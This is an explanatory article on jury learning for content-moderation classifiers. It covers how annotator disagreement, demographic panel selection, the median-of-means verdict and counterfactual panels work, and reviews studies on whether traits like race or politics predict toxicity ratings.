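# Jury learning for content moderation: choosing demographic annotator panels and the risk of confirmation bias

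## How do moderation classifiers learn from people who disagree?

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments an online platform keeps, hides or removes. Large platforms rely heavily on classifiers, which are programs that give a comment a label such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or a score that moderators can sort by. These classifiers learn from examples that people have already judged, and people disagree about how to judge insults, slurs and political jibes.

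Jury learning is a method for handling disagreement among annotators. Classifiers are ordinarily built without anyone choosing a panel. In response, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Jury Learning* that an evaluator should decide openly whose judgements count, by filling the seats of a panel with people of a stated gender, race or political affiliation. The system then predicts how such people would rate a new comment. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) objected that the evaluator may not know which group belongs on the panel, and may pick one through confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever agrees with one's existing beliefs.

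### From five ratings to one label

Developers usually train a moderation classifier by collecting comments and paying several people, called annotators, to rate each one. They merge each comment's ratings into a single label, called the "ground truth", and train a model to predict that label from the text. They then test the model by comparing its predictions with the labels of comments that they kept out of training.

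Majority vote, the simplest way to merge annotators' judgments, gives a comment the label that most of its annotators chose. When annotators rate on a scale, developers usually take the mean or median and use a preset threshold to convert it into a yes or a no. Majority vote and the mean both replace several opinions with one, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) groups them together as "averaging". *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and describes majority vote as still the standard way to resolve disagreement.

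Suppose five annotators rate a comment from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and a score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

| Annotators | Ratings | Votes for "toxic" | Mean | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first five | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.6 | not toxic |
| Two of them replaced | 0, 2, 3, 1, 2 | 4 of 5 | 1.6 | toxic |

Both rows show the same comment, and three of the annotators and their ratings are the same. The label changed because two annotators who saw nothing wrong were replaced by two who did. Such a change is called a flip. The rule for merging ratings can also cause a flip. For example, ratings of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4 make a comment non-toxic by majority vote but toxic by their mean of 1.2. Changing the threshold can cause one too, since the mean of 1.6 in the second row would not make the comment toxic if the threshold were 2.

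When a model predicts ratings instead of labels, researchers often report its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings; lower is better. A model that predicts 0.6 for this comment has zero error against the first group's merged score, which is the mean of their ratings. The same prediction differs from the five individual ratings by 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.4, which gives an MAE of 0.72. An MAE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was calculated against merged scores or individual ratings.

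Perspective, the best-known toxicity scorer, gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 and lets users choose the threshold for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the score corresponds neither to a comment's severity nor to the number of annotators who would object to it, and researchers have tended to choose a threshold study by study, often without reporting it. The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

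### The ratings behind most of the experiments

Most experiments on jury learning use a single dataset, which Kumar, Kelley and colleagues released in 2021 with their paper *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. It holds 107,620 comments, 67% of them from Twitter, 18% from the message board 4chan and 15% from Reddit. The researchers recruited 17,280 US residents as annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Five annotators rated each comment on the 0 to 4 scale, without seeing the conversation around it. The researchers chose five after a pilot with ten ratings per comment, in which the average of the first five ratings was close to the average of all ten for 78% of comments.

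The dataset also records each annotator's gender, age, race and ethnicity, LGBTQ+ identity, education, political affiliation, parental status and the importance of religion to them. Annotators also reported whether they had witnessed or experienced toxic behaviour online, and how serious a problem they thought it was. Few toxicity datasets link ratings to so much information about the annotators. Jury learning depends on that link because an evaluator can fill jury seats only by traits that the dataset records.

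All five annotators gave the same rating on only 15% of the comments. This is a strict test, since a 1 and a 2 count as disagreement. But when Gordon and colleagues split the scale at 1 into toxic and non-toxic, annotators still disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

Kumar's team used Perspective scores to select the comments and deliberately took more from the ranges where a pilot had shown the least agreement, so neither figure describes everyday traffic. Half of the dataset scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A random sample of social media would contain far more harmless comments and very probably less disagreement. The 35.9% applies to borderline cases, where the choice of raters matters most.

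Kumar and colleagues then compared their annotators with Perspective, this time counting a comment as toxic if its median rating was 2 or more. The annotators agreed with Perspective on about half of the comments it scored at 0.9 or higher (the paper gives figures from 45% to 51%) and on 37% of those it scored between 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 1 would have produced more agreement, so part of the gap comes from the researchers' choice of threshold.

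Part of the gap between Perspective's scores and annotators' ratings is model error. Among 100 of the comments whose toxicity Perspective most overrated, 82% contained swearing that the annotators did not mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though every annotator found it not at all toxic. Among 100 comments that Perspective most underrated, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

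### What dissent does to a test score

The test that made toxicity detection look nearly solved around 2020 merged each comment's labels into one, so outvoted annotators did not count. The comments came from a set of 1.8 million released by Jigsaw, with four to ten annotators each, and the best published model reached 0.95 ROC AUC. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the score using each annotator's own opinion as the standard.

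The researchers first had to separate annotators' opinions from their slips. Jigsaw's data include 100,696 repeat ratings, in which an annotator rated the same comment again. If annotators depart from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers to the same comment will differ with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). On comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators had called toxic, 29% of repeated answers differed, which puts *p* at about 0.18. The researchers reduced the weight of each comment's minority label to allow for slips at that rate, then scored the classifier against the remaining opinions.

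The headline result, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 on the ordinary test, while 0.73 is the ceiling, the score of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label correctly. A real model, built to a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, fell from 0.973 to 0.726, so it was already close to the ceiling. Better models since then do not raise this ceiling, because it comes from disagreement among the annotators.

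Recall, the share of toxic judgements that a classifier catches, is more informative. The hypothetical classifier caught 49% of them. The judgements it missed came from individuals who found a comment toxic when the majority did not.

The same correction barely lowered accuracy on a task in which people pick the right sense of a word (to 99.7%), but lowered it by about nine points on image recognition (to 91.1%). The correction assumes that people make slips at similar rates on comments with similar levels of dispute. The researchers checked this assumption on 2,662 cases where one person had rated the same comment at least three times. The true slip rate in those cases was about 10%, and they had estimated 11%.

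### Slips, unclear questions and differing values

Disagreement that survives this correction can still have several causes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes error, ambiguity, impossibility and subjectivity. An error is a failure to follow the instructions, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong box. Ambiguity lies in the instructions, which might not say whether swearing at nobody in particular counts. Impossibility means that the comment itself holds too little information, as with a sarcastic reply cut off from its thread. Subjectivity means that the answer depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) illustrates subjectivity with the sentence "You're being ridiculous." One annotator finds it offensive and another does not, and each would give the same answer if asked again.

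Asking annotators the same question twice is a fairly good way to tell whether they answered carelessly or meant what they said, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such a check reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. Researchers mostly measure whether annotators agree with one another, but annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way.

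There is only a rough indication of how much disagreement about toxicity is mere error. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) re-examined apparent disagreements about Reddit comments and found that they often came from defensible readings of the same text. There is a firmer number for the related task of comparing chatbot answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports a count in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

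The right response to disagreement among annotators depends on its cause. A developer can retrain or drop careless annotators, rewrite a vague instruction, or show more of the conversation. Dropping annotators for their values is different from dropping them for carelessness, but developers do confuse the two. Fleisig and colleagues trace the confusion to the word "bias". An annotator whose ratings are far from the mean is biased in the statistical sense, but may belong to the community the comment attacks and understand the comment better than the other annotators do. In that case, the mean rating may be the one that reflects prejudice.

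Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions for subjectivity too. These may not help much, since Gordon and colleagues mention a study of hate speech in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement. And when an instruction does settle a question of values, the person who wrote it has answered that question for the annotators.

### The implicit panel

If reasonable annotators keep disagreeing, a single label can reflect only some of their views, and which ones depends largely on who happened to rate the comment. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues calculated each demographic group's share of the annotators for every comment in the Kumar dataset, then averaged those shares across all comments. These averages describe the implicit panel of any standard classifier trained on the data. That panel is 74% White, or about nine seats out of twelve.

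That mix reflects who takes small paid jobs on Mechanical Turk, where US workers are disproportionately white and young, rather than a deliberate choice. Majority vote then magnifies the imbalance. If annotators had been assigned to comments at random in these proportions, non-white annotators would have formed a majority of the five annotators on roughly one comment in nine. This calculation doesn't show whether people of the same race rate alike, but Fleisig and colleagues report that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators.

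A model trained on every individual rating still has an implicit panel. Because it must give one answer per comment, it makes the smallest total error by matching the majority's rating.

For many classifiers, the implicit panel is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues found no documentation of the demographics of Perspective's annotators, so outsiders can measure its skewed results but can't trace them to any group of annotators. In newer datasets, a language model often writes the labels. Schouten and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the 125,000 comments in their training set, while native speakers labelled only the test set of just under 3,000. Munir and colleagues describe a broader shift toward having people check labels proposed by a model, and warn that these checkers tend to confirm any plausible suggestion. A classifier trained on a language model's labels still reflects somebody's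 judgement, but the developer has no annotators whose traits could be counted.

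## How does jury learning turn a chosen panel into a label?

In jury learning, the evaluator specifies the panel seat by seat instead of leaving its makeup implicit. Gordon and colleagues' system predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a comment, draws 100 panels that fit the evaluator's description, and averages the predicted ratings within each panel. It takes the median of those 100 averages as the verdict and labels the comment toxic if the verdict is 1 or more on the 0 to 4 scale.

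Nobody contacts the annotators again, and they never discuss the comment. Gordon and colleagues borrow only two features of courtroom juries, which are that several people vote and that someone selects them. In American courts the two sides argue over who may sit on a jury, but here one evaluator can choose the panel alone. The researchers recommend that organisations publish their panels so that users can object to them.

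### Filling twelve seats

The evaluator starts with twelve empty seats, the usual size of an American jury, though the system accepts any number that the dataset can fill. The evaluator then gives each seat a "juror sheet", a short list of traits. One sheet might specify only a Black juror, and another a Black LGBTQ+ woman. The evaluator can also choose particular annotators instead of listing traits.

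Any trait that a juror sheet doesn't specify is left to chance. A seat for "a woman" goes to a random woman from the dataset, who will usually be white because most of the annotators are. An evaluator who asks only for six women and six men therefore balances the panel by gender but keeps roughly the racial mix of the implicit panel.

Whoever fills in the sheets also has to decide how to handle overlapping traits. *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a parents' forum whose moderator wants a panel of twelve with six women and eight parents. That panel could include anywhere from two to six mothers, so the person filling in the sheets must either specify which seats go to mothers or leave that to the draw.

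Each trait an evaluator specifies for a juror leaves fewer annotators who match. Only 1% of the annotators Kumar and colleagues recruited, about 170 people, described themselves as non-binary. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2,500 combinations of gender, race, education, age, politics and LGBTQ+ status in the same dataset, an average of roughly seven people per combination. Evaluators rarely need to specify all six traits, but one who did could seldom fill a twelve-seat jury with people who share the same combination.

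When a group has too few annotators, the interface blocks the choice and prompts the evaluator to collect more data. When Gordon's team ran panels that real moderators had designed, they had to drop about 4% of the juror sheets because the dataset had too few annotators of the kind requested.

### Predicting a rating from someone who never saw the comment

Film services face a similar prediction problem. They predict what a viewer will think of a film from how that viewer, and others with similar tastes, rated earlier ones. But many viewers have usually rated a film by the time a service recommends it, whereas no annotator has rated the new comment, so the model can use only its text. Engineers call this lack of ratings for a new item the cold start problem.

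The way Kumar's team collected the ratings makes the problem worse. Each group of five people rated the same twenty comments, so most annotators share comments with at most four others. To compare an annotator with anyone else, the model has to rely on similarities between the different comments they rated.

The model first uses BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, to turn the comment into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Comments with similar content get similar vectors. The model then joins the comment's vector to a vector of 32 numbers for the annotator and to vectors for the annotator's groups, such as women or conservatives.

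All women share one "woman" vector, so thousands of people's ratings help set it. The annotator's own vector captures how that person differs from the groups. Both kinds start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to bring the predicted ratings closer to the real ones.

The model has little data about any one annotator, since most rated only about twenty comments and each annotator's individual vector alone has 32 numbers. The group vectors partly make up for this by adding information from people who share a trait with the annotator. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can rely too much on this information and miss how an unusual annotator differs from others with the same recorded traits.

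The joined list then passes through a Deep & Cross Network, a design developed for recommender systems. Its cross layers multiply inputs together to capture the effects of combinations. TensorFlow's *Deep & Cross Network (DCN)*, a tutorial for the software library that Gordon's team used, gives the example of an online shop. A customer who has bought bananas or cookbooks may want a blender, but one who has bought both is much more likely to want one than either purchase alone suggests. For comments, the useful combination might be swearing in the text and a religious annotator.

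Each cross layer computes

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*₀ ⊙ (*W*ₗ*x*ₗ + *b*ₗ) + *x*ₗ

where *x*₀ is the original joined list, *x*ₗ is the list that enters the layer, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Training sets the weights *W*ₗ and *b*ₗ. One layer produces products of two inputs, and each further layer adds one more factor, so the three layers in Gordon's model can multiply up to four inputs together. Next to them sits the "deep" part, an ordinary neural network, also of three layers, which can learn patterns that don't reduce to simple products.

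On the tutorial's invented blender data, a cross network with 16 parameters had an error of 0.007, against 0.110 for an ordinary network with 166,401. But the formula used to generate that data included products of the inputs. On real film ratings, the errors were 0.933 and 0.939, a difference of less than 1%. Cross layers are a sensible choice for jury learning, but the vectors for individual annotators probably matter more.

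Gordon's team first trained BERTweet further on Jigsaw's large set of toxicity labels. They then trained the whole model on the Kumar ratings for two passes through the data, froze the language model, and trained the remaining parts for eight more passes. They froze it because language models of this kind soon start to memorise their training examples, while the new vectors still needed more training. Training used a single graphics card. The finished model's predictions of individual annotators' ratings are off by 0.61 points on average.

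### From 100 panels to one verdict

Two panels can fit the same description and still disagree, because one might include six women who mind swearing and another six who don't. The system can draw 100 panels to show how much the outcome depends on which people happen to be selected.

The verdict is the median of the panels' averages, so it is 1 or more when most of the 100 panels average 1 or more. Except in ties, the final label is therefore the one most panels would give. Jury learning still ends in a majority vote, but the voters are simulated panels, and the evaluator has decided who can sit on them.

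The system takes the mean of the ratings within each panel, so four jurors who rate a comment 3 can outweigh eight who rate it 0. In datasets where annotators answered yes or no, it takes a majority vote instead, and the eight would win. Whether a group with four seats can decide the label therefore depends on the kind of ratings in the data.

### How much protection does the median give?

Statisticians call this method a median of means, and Gordon and colleagues cite Lecué and Lerasle's *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) for it. A single absurd value can ruin a mean. If the model predicted a rating of a million for one juror, that panel's mean would be useless. A median stays reliable as long as fewer than half the values are absurd, so the median of means is reliable as long as most panels contain no absurd prediction.

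With twelve seats, that condition fails even if the model badly misjudges only a small share of the annotators. If that share is *e*, a panel avoids all of them with probability (1 − *e*)¹², which falls below one half when *e* passes 1 − 2^(−1/12), or about 5.6%. Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard (2020), in *K-bMOM*, proved that this is the breaking point when the panels are drawn at random and their number is very large.

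The table shows what happens if the model predicts ratings that are 2 points too high for some jurors and correct for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that all the jurors would actually give the same rating and that the system draws many panels.

| Jurors overrated by 2 points | Panels with none of them | Rise in the overall mean | Rise in the median panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.02 | 0 |
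| 5% | 54% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10% | 28% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 50% | under 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The median removes all of the error in the first two rows, very little in the third, and none in the last two. If nearly every juror's prediction is wrong in the same direction, nearly every panel's average is too, so the median of those averages is no better than the rest. This would happen if BERTweet missed sarcasm or didn't recognise a new slur. Gordon and colleagues say that the method is less effective against such errors.

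Even the first two rows make the method look better than it is, because real jurors differ in their ratings. Suppose those ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, meaning they typically fall about that far from the average. Panel averages then vary by about 0.2 by chance, which hides the gap between panels with a misjudged juror and panels without one. If the model overestimates the ratings of 5% of jurors, the median panel now rises by about 0.09, almost as much as the overall mean. The median protects well against extreme values, but a scale from 0 to 4 leaves little room for them. Most of the protection comes from averaging within each panel, since one misjudged juror in twelve can move the panel's mean by at most a third of a point.

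Errors about a single group are harder to average out. If the model predicts Black annotators' ratings half a point too low and the evaluator gives them six of the 12 seats, the average rating of each of the 100 panels will be a quarter of a point too low. The more seats an evaluator gives a group, the more the verdict depends on how well the model predicts that group's ratings.

### What the evaluator sees

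The system mainly displays the 100 panels' verdicts as a histogram, but it can also report the result in numbers. In Gordon and colleagues' sample output, eight of the twelve jurors on the displayed panel (67%) voted "toxic", and 85% of all the sampled panels reached that verdict. The 67% reflects disagreement within one panel, while the 85% is how often a different draw of people would have led to the same label.

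The evaluator can open any panel from the histogram and sort its jurors by sheet, vote or trait. Clicking on a juror shows that person's predicted rating, background and past ratings, and the model's average error for them. The display also shows where each juror falls in the range of predictions for everyone in the same group, so an evaluator can see, for example, that a conservative juror who found the comment toxic is unusual among conservatives.

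These displays are meant to prevent the ecological fallacy, which means inferring an individual's view from the average of that person's group. Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals, rather than using one model to represent each group, so that disagreement within a group stays visible. They concede that the single final verdict can still lead an evaluator to treat a group as unanimous.

The histogram understates the uncertainty. It leaves out the model's own errors and shows less variation than panels of real people would produce. The model was trained to minimise squared error, which pushes each prediction towards the average of the ratings a given juror might give such a comment, and these averages vary less than actual ratings do.

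Small groups narrow the histogram further. Nobody can sit twice on the same panel, so a group needs at least as many annotators as seats. If it has exactly that many, the same people sit on all 100 panels and add nothing to the spread, even though the model may have very little data on them. With eight annotators for six seats, the group's average varies from panel to panel by only about half as much as it would if the group were large. A narrow histogram can therefore mean that a group agrees or that it has few members in the dataset.

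The evaluator can change the panel's makeup at any time and see how the verdict changes. This helps them learn what each group contributes, but it also lets them adjust the panel until it gives the answer they had in mind.

### Panels that change with the topic

A panel can be the same for every comment, but Gordon and colleagues also let its composition depend on the comment's subject, reasoning that women may have more relevant experience of misogyny and Black annotators of racism. In their sample code, six of the twelve seats stay the same for every comment. The other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm".

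The order of those rules matters because the code checks for "#blm" only if it doesn't find "#metoo". A tweet with both hashtags, perhaps about the harassment of a Black woman, therefore gets six extra women and no extra Black jurors. A third rule could reserve the seats for Black women, but someone has to think of it in advance, and the dataset has to contain enough Black women annotators.

Hashtags are also a crude guide, since much abuse has none. The researchers suggest that software could sort comments by topic instead. They also imagine a news-sharing site whose founder and users agree to fill four of the twelve jury seats according to the news category in which a comment appears, so comments on women's rights stories get four additional women. This rule is simple and easy to explain, but the category describes the article's subject, and a comment under the article may attack someone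 else.

With topic rules, the evaluator must define the topics, decide how the system will recognise them, and choose a panel for each instead of one panel for all comments. Two comments with nearly the same wording can go to different panels because only one has a hashtag.

### The smallest change that flips the label

The interface helps an evaluator see how much a label depends on the chosen panel by showing a counterfactual panel, the most similar panel that would have produced the opposite label.

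Gordon and colleagues define "closest" with a formula. Let *p*ₖ be the number of seats that group *k* has now, *q*ₖ the number it would have on the new panel, and *s*ₖ the average rating that the model predicts for the group. For a comment that is currently non-toxic, the task is to

minimise Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

subject to Σ *q*ₖ = 12 and (Σ *q*ₖ*s*ₖ) / 12 > 1,

where each *q*ₖ is a whole number and none is negative. In words, the program looks for the smallest sum of squared changes in seats that keeps the total at twelve and lifts the mean score above 1. For a toxic comment it looks for a panel whose mean falls below the line. (The formula requires a mean above 1, while the team's experiments counted a mean of exactly 1 as toxic. This matters only for exact ties.)

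Suppose the model predicts mean ratings of 0.6 for group A, 1.1 for group B and 1.8 for group C, and the evaluator has given them six, four and two seats. The panel's mean is (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.1 + 2 × 1.8) / 12 = 0.97, so the panel labels the comment non-toxic. Moving one seat from one group to another changes the mean by a twelfth of the difference between the two groups' mean ratings. The last column shows how many panels would label the comment toxic if jurors' ratings within each group again varied with a standard deviation of 0.7.

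| Change | Seats for A, B, C | Mean | Label | Cost | Panels voting "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 4, 2 | 0.97 | non-toxic | 0 | 43% |
| One seat from A to B | 5, 5, 2 | 1.01 | toxic | 2 | 52% |
| One seat from A to C | 5, 4, 3 | 1.07 | toxic | 2 | 63% |
| One seat from B to C | 6, 3, 3 | 1.03 | toxic | 2 | 55% |

Each of the three changes flips the label, and the formula gives them all the same size, (−1)² + 1² = 2, because each takes a seat from one group and gives it to another. A program that displayed only the first row to flip the label might lead the evaluator to think that group B had too few seats, while the next row would suggest the same about group C. Listing every change that ties for the smallest size would be more informative. Three groups can share twelve seats in only 91 ways, so a computer can check them all.

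When moving one seat isn't enough, squaring the changes favors spreading them across groups, even if that replaces more jurors. Moving two seats from A to B gives a total of 2² + 2² = 8. Moving one seat within each of three separate pairs of groups gives only 6, so it counts as the smaller change even though it replaces three jurors instead of two. No change would work if every group's predicted mean were below 1, because no mixture of the groups could then make the comment toxic.

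When the evaluator runs this search on groups, each group has a single score, so the calculation leaves out disagreement within the group. The last column of the table includes it. Moving a seat from A to B changes the comment's label from non-toxic to toxic, but the share of panels that call it toxic rises only from 43% to 52%. Because the mean is so close to the cutoff, drawing another 100 panels from the same description would reverse the label more than a third of the time.

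## Does choosing a demographic group choose a point of view?

Giving six seats to Black jurors changes a verdict only if Black annotators rate the comment differently, on average, from the people they replace, and the model predicts their ratings well enough to capture the difference.

### How far can a change of seats move the verdict?

Since each seat counts for a twelfth of a panel's score, moving *k* seats from group A to group B changes the score by

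(*k* / 12) × (*s*_B − *s*_A)

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two groups' mean ratings of that comment. If the groups are 0.3 points apart and the evaluator moves six seats, the score moves by 6/12 × 0.3 = 0.15. When the new group is the stricter one, this flips only comments that scored between 0.85 and 1 before the change. Moving all twelve seats would shift the score by no more than the gap itself, 0.3.

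Individual ratings also overlap considerably between groups whose averages differ. Xu and colleagues calculated that the ratings of a single comment in the Kumar dataset have an average standard deviation of 0.73. Suppose two groups are 0.3 points apart and ratings within each have a standard deviation of 0.7. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the stricter group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. Six random members of the stricter group have a higher average than six from the other group 77% of the time. Averaging over 100 panels makes the gap between the groups visible, even though members of the same group still rate differently.

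White annotators may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that it would be a mistake to infer from this that any particular white annotator will. Gordon and colleagues guard against this mistake by predicting each juror's response separately. They note that how much jurors from the same group disagree depends on how well the chosen traits explain disagreement.

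That safeguard covers prediction but not selection, because the evaluator still fills most seats by trait before seeing how anyone rates. Filling seats by trait is reasonable if the evaluator wants the group's average, since random draws from the group will produce it, but the evaluator would be wrong to treat one conservative juror's vote as the conservative view.

### How well does the model predict the jurors?

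Gordon and colleagues tested their model on 24,545 individual ratings of 5,000 comments that it had not seen in training. For comparison, they trained a standard classifier, which gives one prediction per comment regardless of who is rating. The classifier's mean absolute error was 0.90, modestly better than the error of about 1.05 that Xu and colleagues found for guessing the dataset's mean rating every time.

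A version of the jury model that used annotators' group traits but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81. Adding individual identities reduced the error to 0.61. If errors are distributed similarly in all three models, squared error was about 19% lower with traits and 54% lower with both than in the model that used neither.

The first improvement combines the value of the traits with a change in training, because the standard classifier learned from merged labels and the group version from individual ratings. The second shows that individuals differ in ways their recorded traits don't capture, but not whether the traits still help once the model has the individual's own ratings to learn from. Testing that would require a version with identities and no traits, which Gordon's team did not report.

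Their other comparisons set the standard classifier against the full model:

| What the models predict | Standard classifier | Full jury model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Ratings by white annotators | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Ratings by Asian annotators | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Ratings by jurors on panels that moderators designed | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Average rating by ten people | 0.41 | 0.27 |

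The standard classifier's error is highest for Black annotators, at 1.12. The full model reduces it to 0.65 and nearly closes the gap between groups. This is good evidence that a single answer per comment serves Black annotators badly, but weaker evidence that they share a point of view. The higher error could mean that they rate comments higher than the classifier predicts, or lower, or that they disagree more among themselves. Since the full model also uses individual identity, the improvement can't be attributed to race alone.

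The last row comes closest to testing a verdict. Gordon's team took 550 comments, each rated by ten people, predicted those people's ratings, and compared the predicted average with the real one. The standard classifier had no information about who had rated each comment, so its larger error shows how much the identity of a small group matters. But the raters were whoever happened to do the job, so the test doesn't cover panels that someone composed on purpose, such as one with six Black jurors.

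If the model's errors for ten jurors were independent, averaging would reduce the error from 0.61 to about 0.19. The actual figure was 0.27, so the model tends to misjudge several jurors in the same direction. By a rough calculation, an error of about 0.2 would remain however many seats the panel had. That is larger than the 0.15 change from moving six seats between groups that differ by 0.3. An error that affects every juror equally doesn't change the difference between two panels, but it changes which comments are close enough to the threshold for that difference to reverse the decision.

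### Do traits add anything to a person's own ratings?

Orlikowski and colleagues ran the missing comparison on a sample of the same dataset, containing 111,780 ratings from 5,002 annotators. They counted ratings of 2 or more as toxic and trained three kinds of model to predict whether each annotator would rate an item as toxic.

The first model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator, so it learned how individuals label without any information about their traits. The second added a layer for each demographic group, shared by all its members, with separate versions for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. The third had the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled the annotators among the groups while keeping the group sizes. Extra layers can improve a model simply by making it bigger, and the shuffled version shows how much of any improvement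 comes from the added size.

They measured macro F1, which is the average of two scores, one for toxic judgements and one for non-toxic judgements. The toxic score combines how many of the toxic judgements a model catches with how often it is right when it calls something toxic. The non-toxic score works the same way. A perfect score is 1.

| Annotators | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
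|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.680 | 0.677 | 0.676 |
| Women | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.624 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0.594 | 0.604 | 0.605 |
| Non-binary people | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.580 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Real age groups seemed to help with the youngest annotators, but random groups helped just as much. The sample had only 23 non-binary annotators, and their scores varied by 0.06 or 0.07 between runs, so there could be a real effect in either direction that the last row doesn't show.

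This result doesn't contradict Gordon's. Gordon's team started with groups and then added individuals, and Orlikowski's team did the reverse. Traits can improve predictions when a model has no other information about the annotator, yet add nothing once it has learned from twenty of that person's ratings. Orlikowski's team also point out that Gordon's team predicted a rating from 0 to 4 instead of a yes or no, used a different kind of model, and tested on a different selection of comments.

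The choice of traits matters too. Orlikowski's team did not test race or political affiliation, and they tested one trait at a time, so they couldn't detect an effect specific to, say, Black women. They also expected traits to matter more in datasets where the comments are about the groups being modelled, whereas Kumar's comments cover toxicity of every kind.

Orlikowski's result matters less for choosing a panel than for designing the jury model. An evaluator who asks for "a woman" has to judge the juror's likely ratings from that trait alone. Gordon's 0.81 is closer to a measure of how well this works than Orlikowski's comparison is, though it was computed using every recorded trait at once, and most juror sheets list only one or two. If Orlikowski's result also holds for race and politics, the group vectors could be removed from the model with little loss of accuracy for annotators who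 have rated enough comments.

### Race, and what people think about toxic posts

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tested which facts about an annotator are most useful. They also used Kumar's data, but described each annotator to a language model in plain English, listing traits such as age, race, gender and education. A further sentence gave the annotator's survey answers about life online. The model's error was 0.88 with the comment alone, 0.79 with either the demographic description or the survey answers added, and 0.69 with both.

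They then trained models with one fact at a time:

| Single fact about the annotator | Error |
|---|---|
| Whether they think toxic posts are a problem | 0.87 |
| Race | 0.88 |
| Importance of religion | 0.92 |
| Whether they have seen toxic content | 0.95 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Gender, education, politics or LGBTQ+ status | 1.0 |

Among the models given one demographic trait, the one given the annotator's race did best, but it only matched the model given no information about the annotator. The others did worse, which is odd because a model should be able to ignore a useless fact. Training must have gone less well in those runs, so the ranking of the traits is more trustworthy than the sizes of the differences. The result is still discouraging for an evaluator who fills panel seats by gender or politics.

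The order changes when traits are ranked by regression coefficient. Xu and colleagues fitted a regression to ratings in the same dataset and found that age had the largest coefficient, followed by education and then race. The two rankings can differ because a small group with unusual ratings can produce a large coefficient, while prediction error reflects how much a trait helps across everyone. Evaluators therefore have no settled answer about which trait matters most.

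Fleisig and colleagues also searched for a short list of facts by repeatedly adding whichever one reduced the error most. Three were enough to match the full demographic description at 0.79: race, opinion on toxic posts, and the kinds of social media the person uses. The last two are survey answers. It isn't surprising that the opinion on toxic posts helps, since someone who thinks they are a serious problem presumably finds more posts toxic.

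An evaluator could select jurors by how serious a problem they consider toxicity, and their ratings would probably differ more than those of jurors chosen by gender. But filling a panel with people who consider toxicity a serious problem comes close to choosing the verdict, and the evaluator could no longer defend the panel as representing a community.

Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared demographics with both survey answers and people's past ratings in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*. They tried four language models: two received the information in a prompt, and two turned it into vectors for a small network that predicted the rating. The table compares their best model with the two earlier studies.

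| Information besides the comment | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues | Jaggi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | – | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Identity or past ratings | – | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Demographics, and identity or past ratings | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Demographics and survey answers | – | 0.69 | 0.64 |
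| All of these | – | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Figures in different columns come from different models, so comparisons are safest within a column. Demographics alone reduced the error by 0.09, 0.09 and 0.04. The smallest improvement came with the strongest text model, which had a lower error without any facts about the annotator (0.75) than Gordon's model had with all the annotator's traits (0.81).

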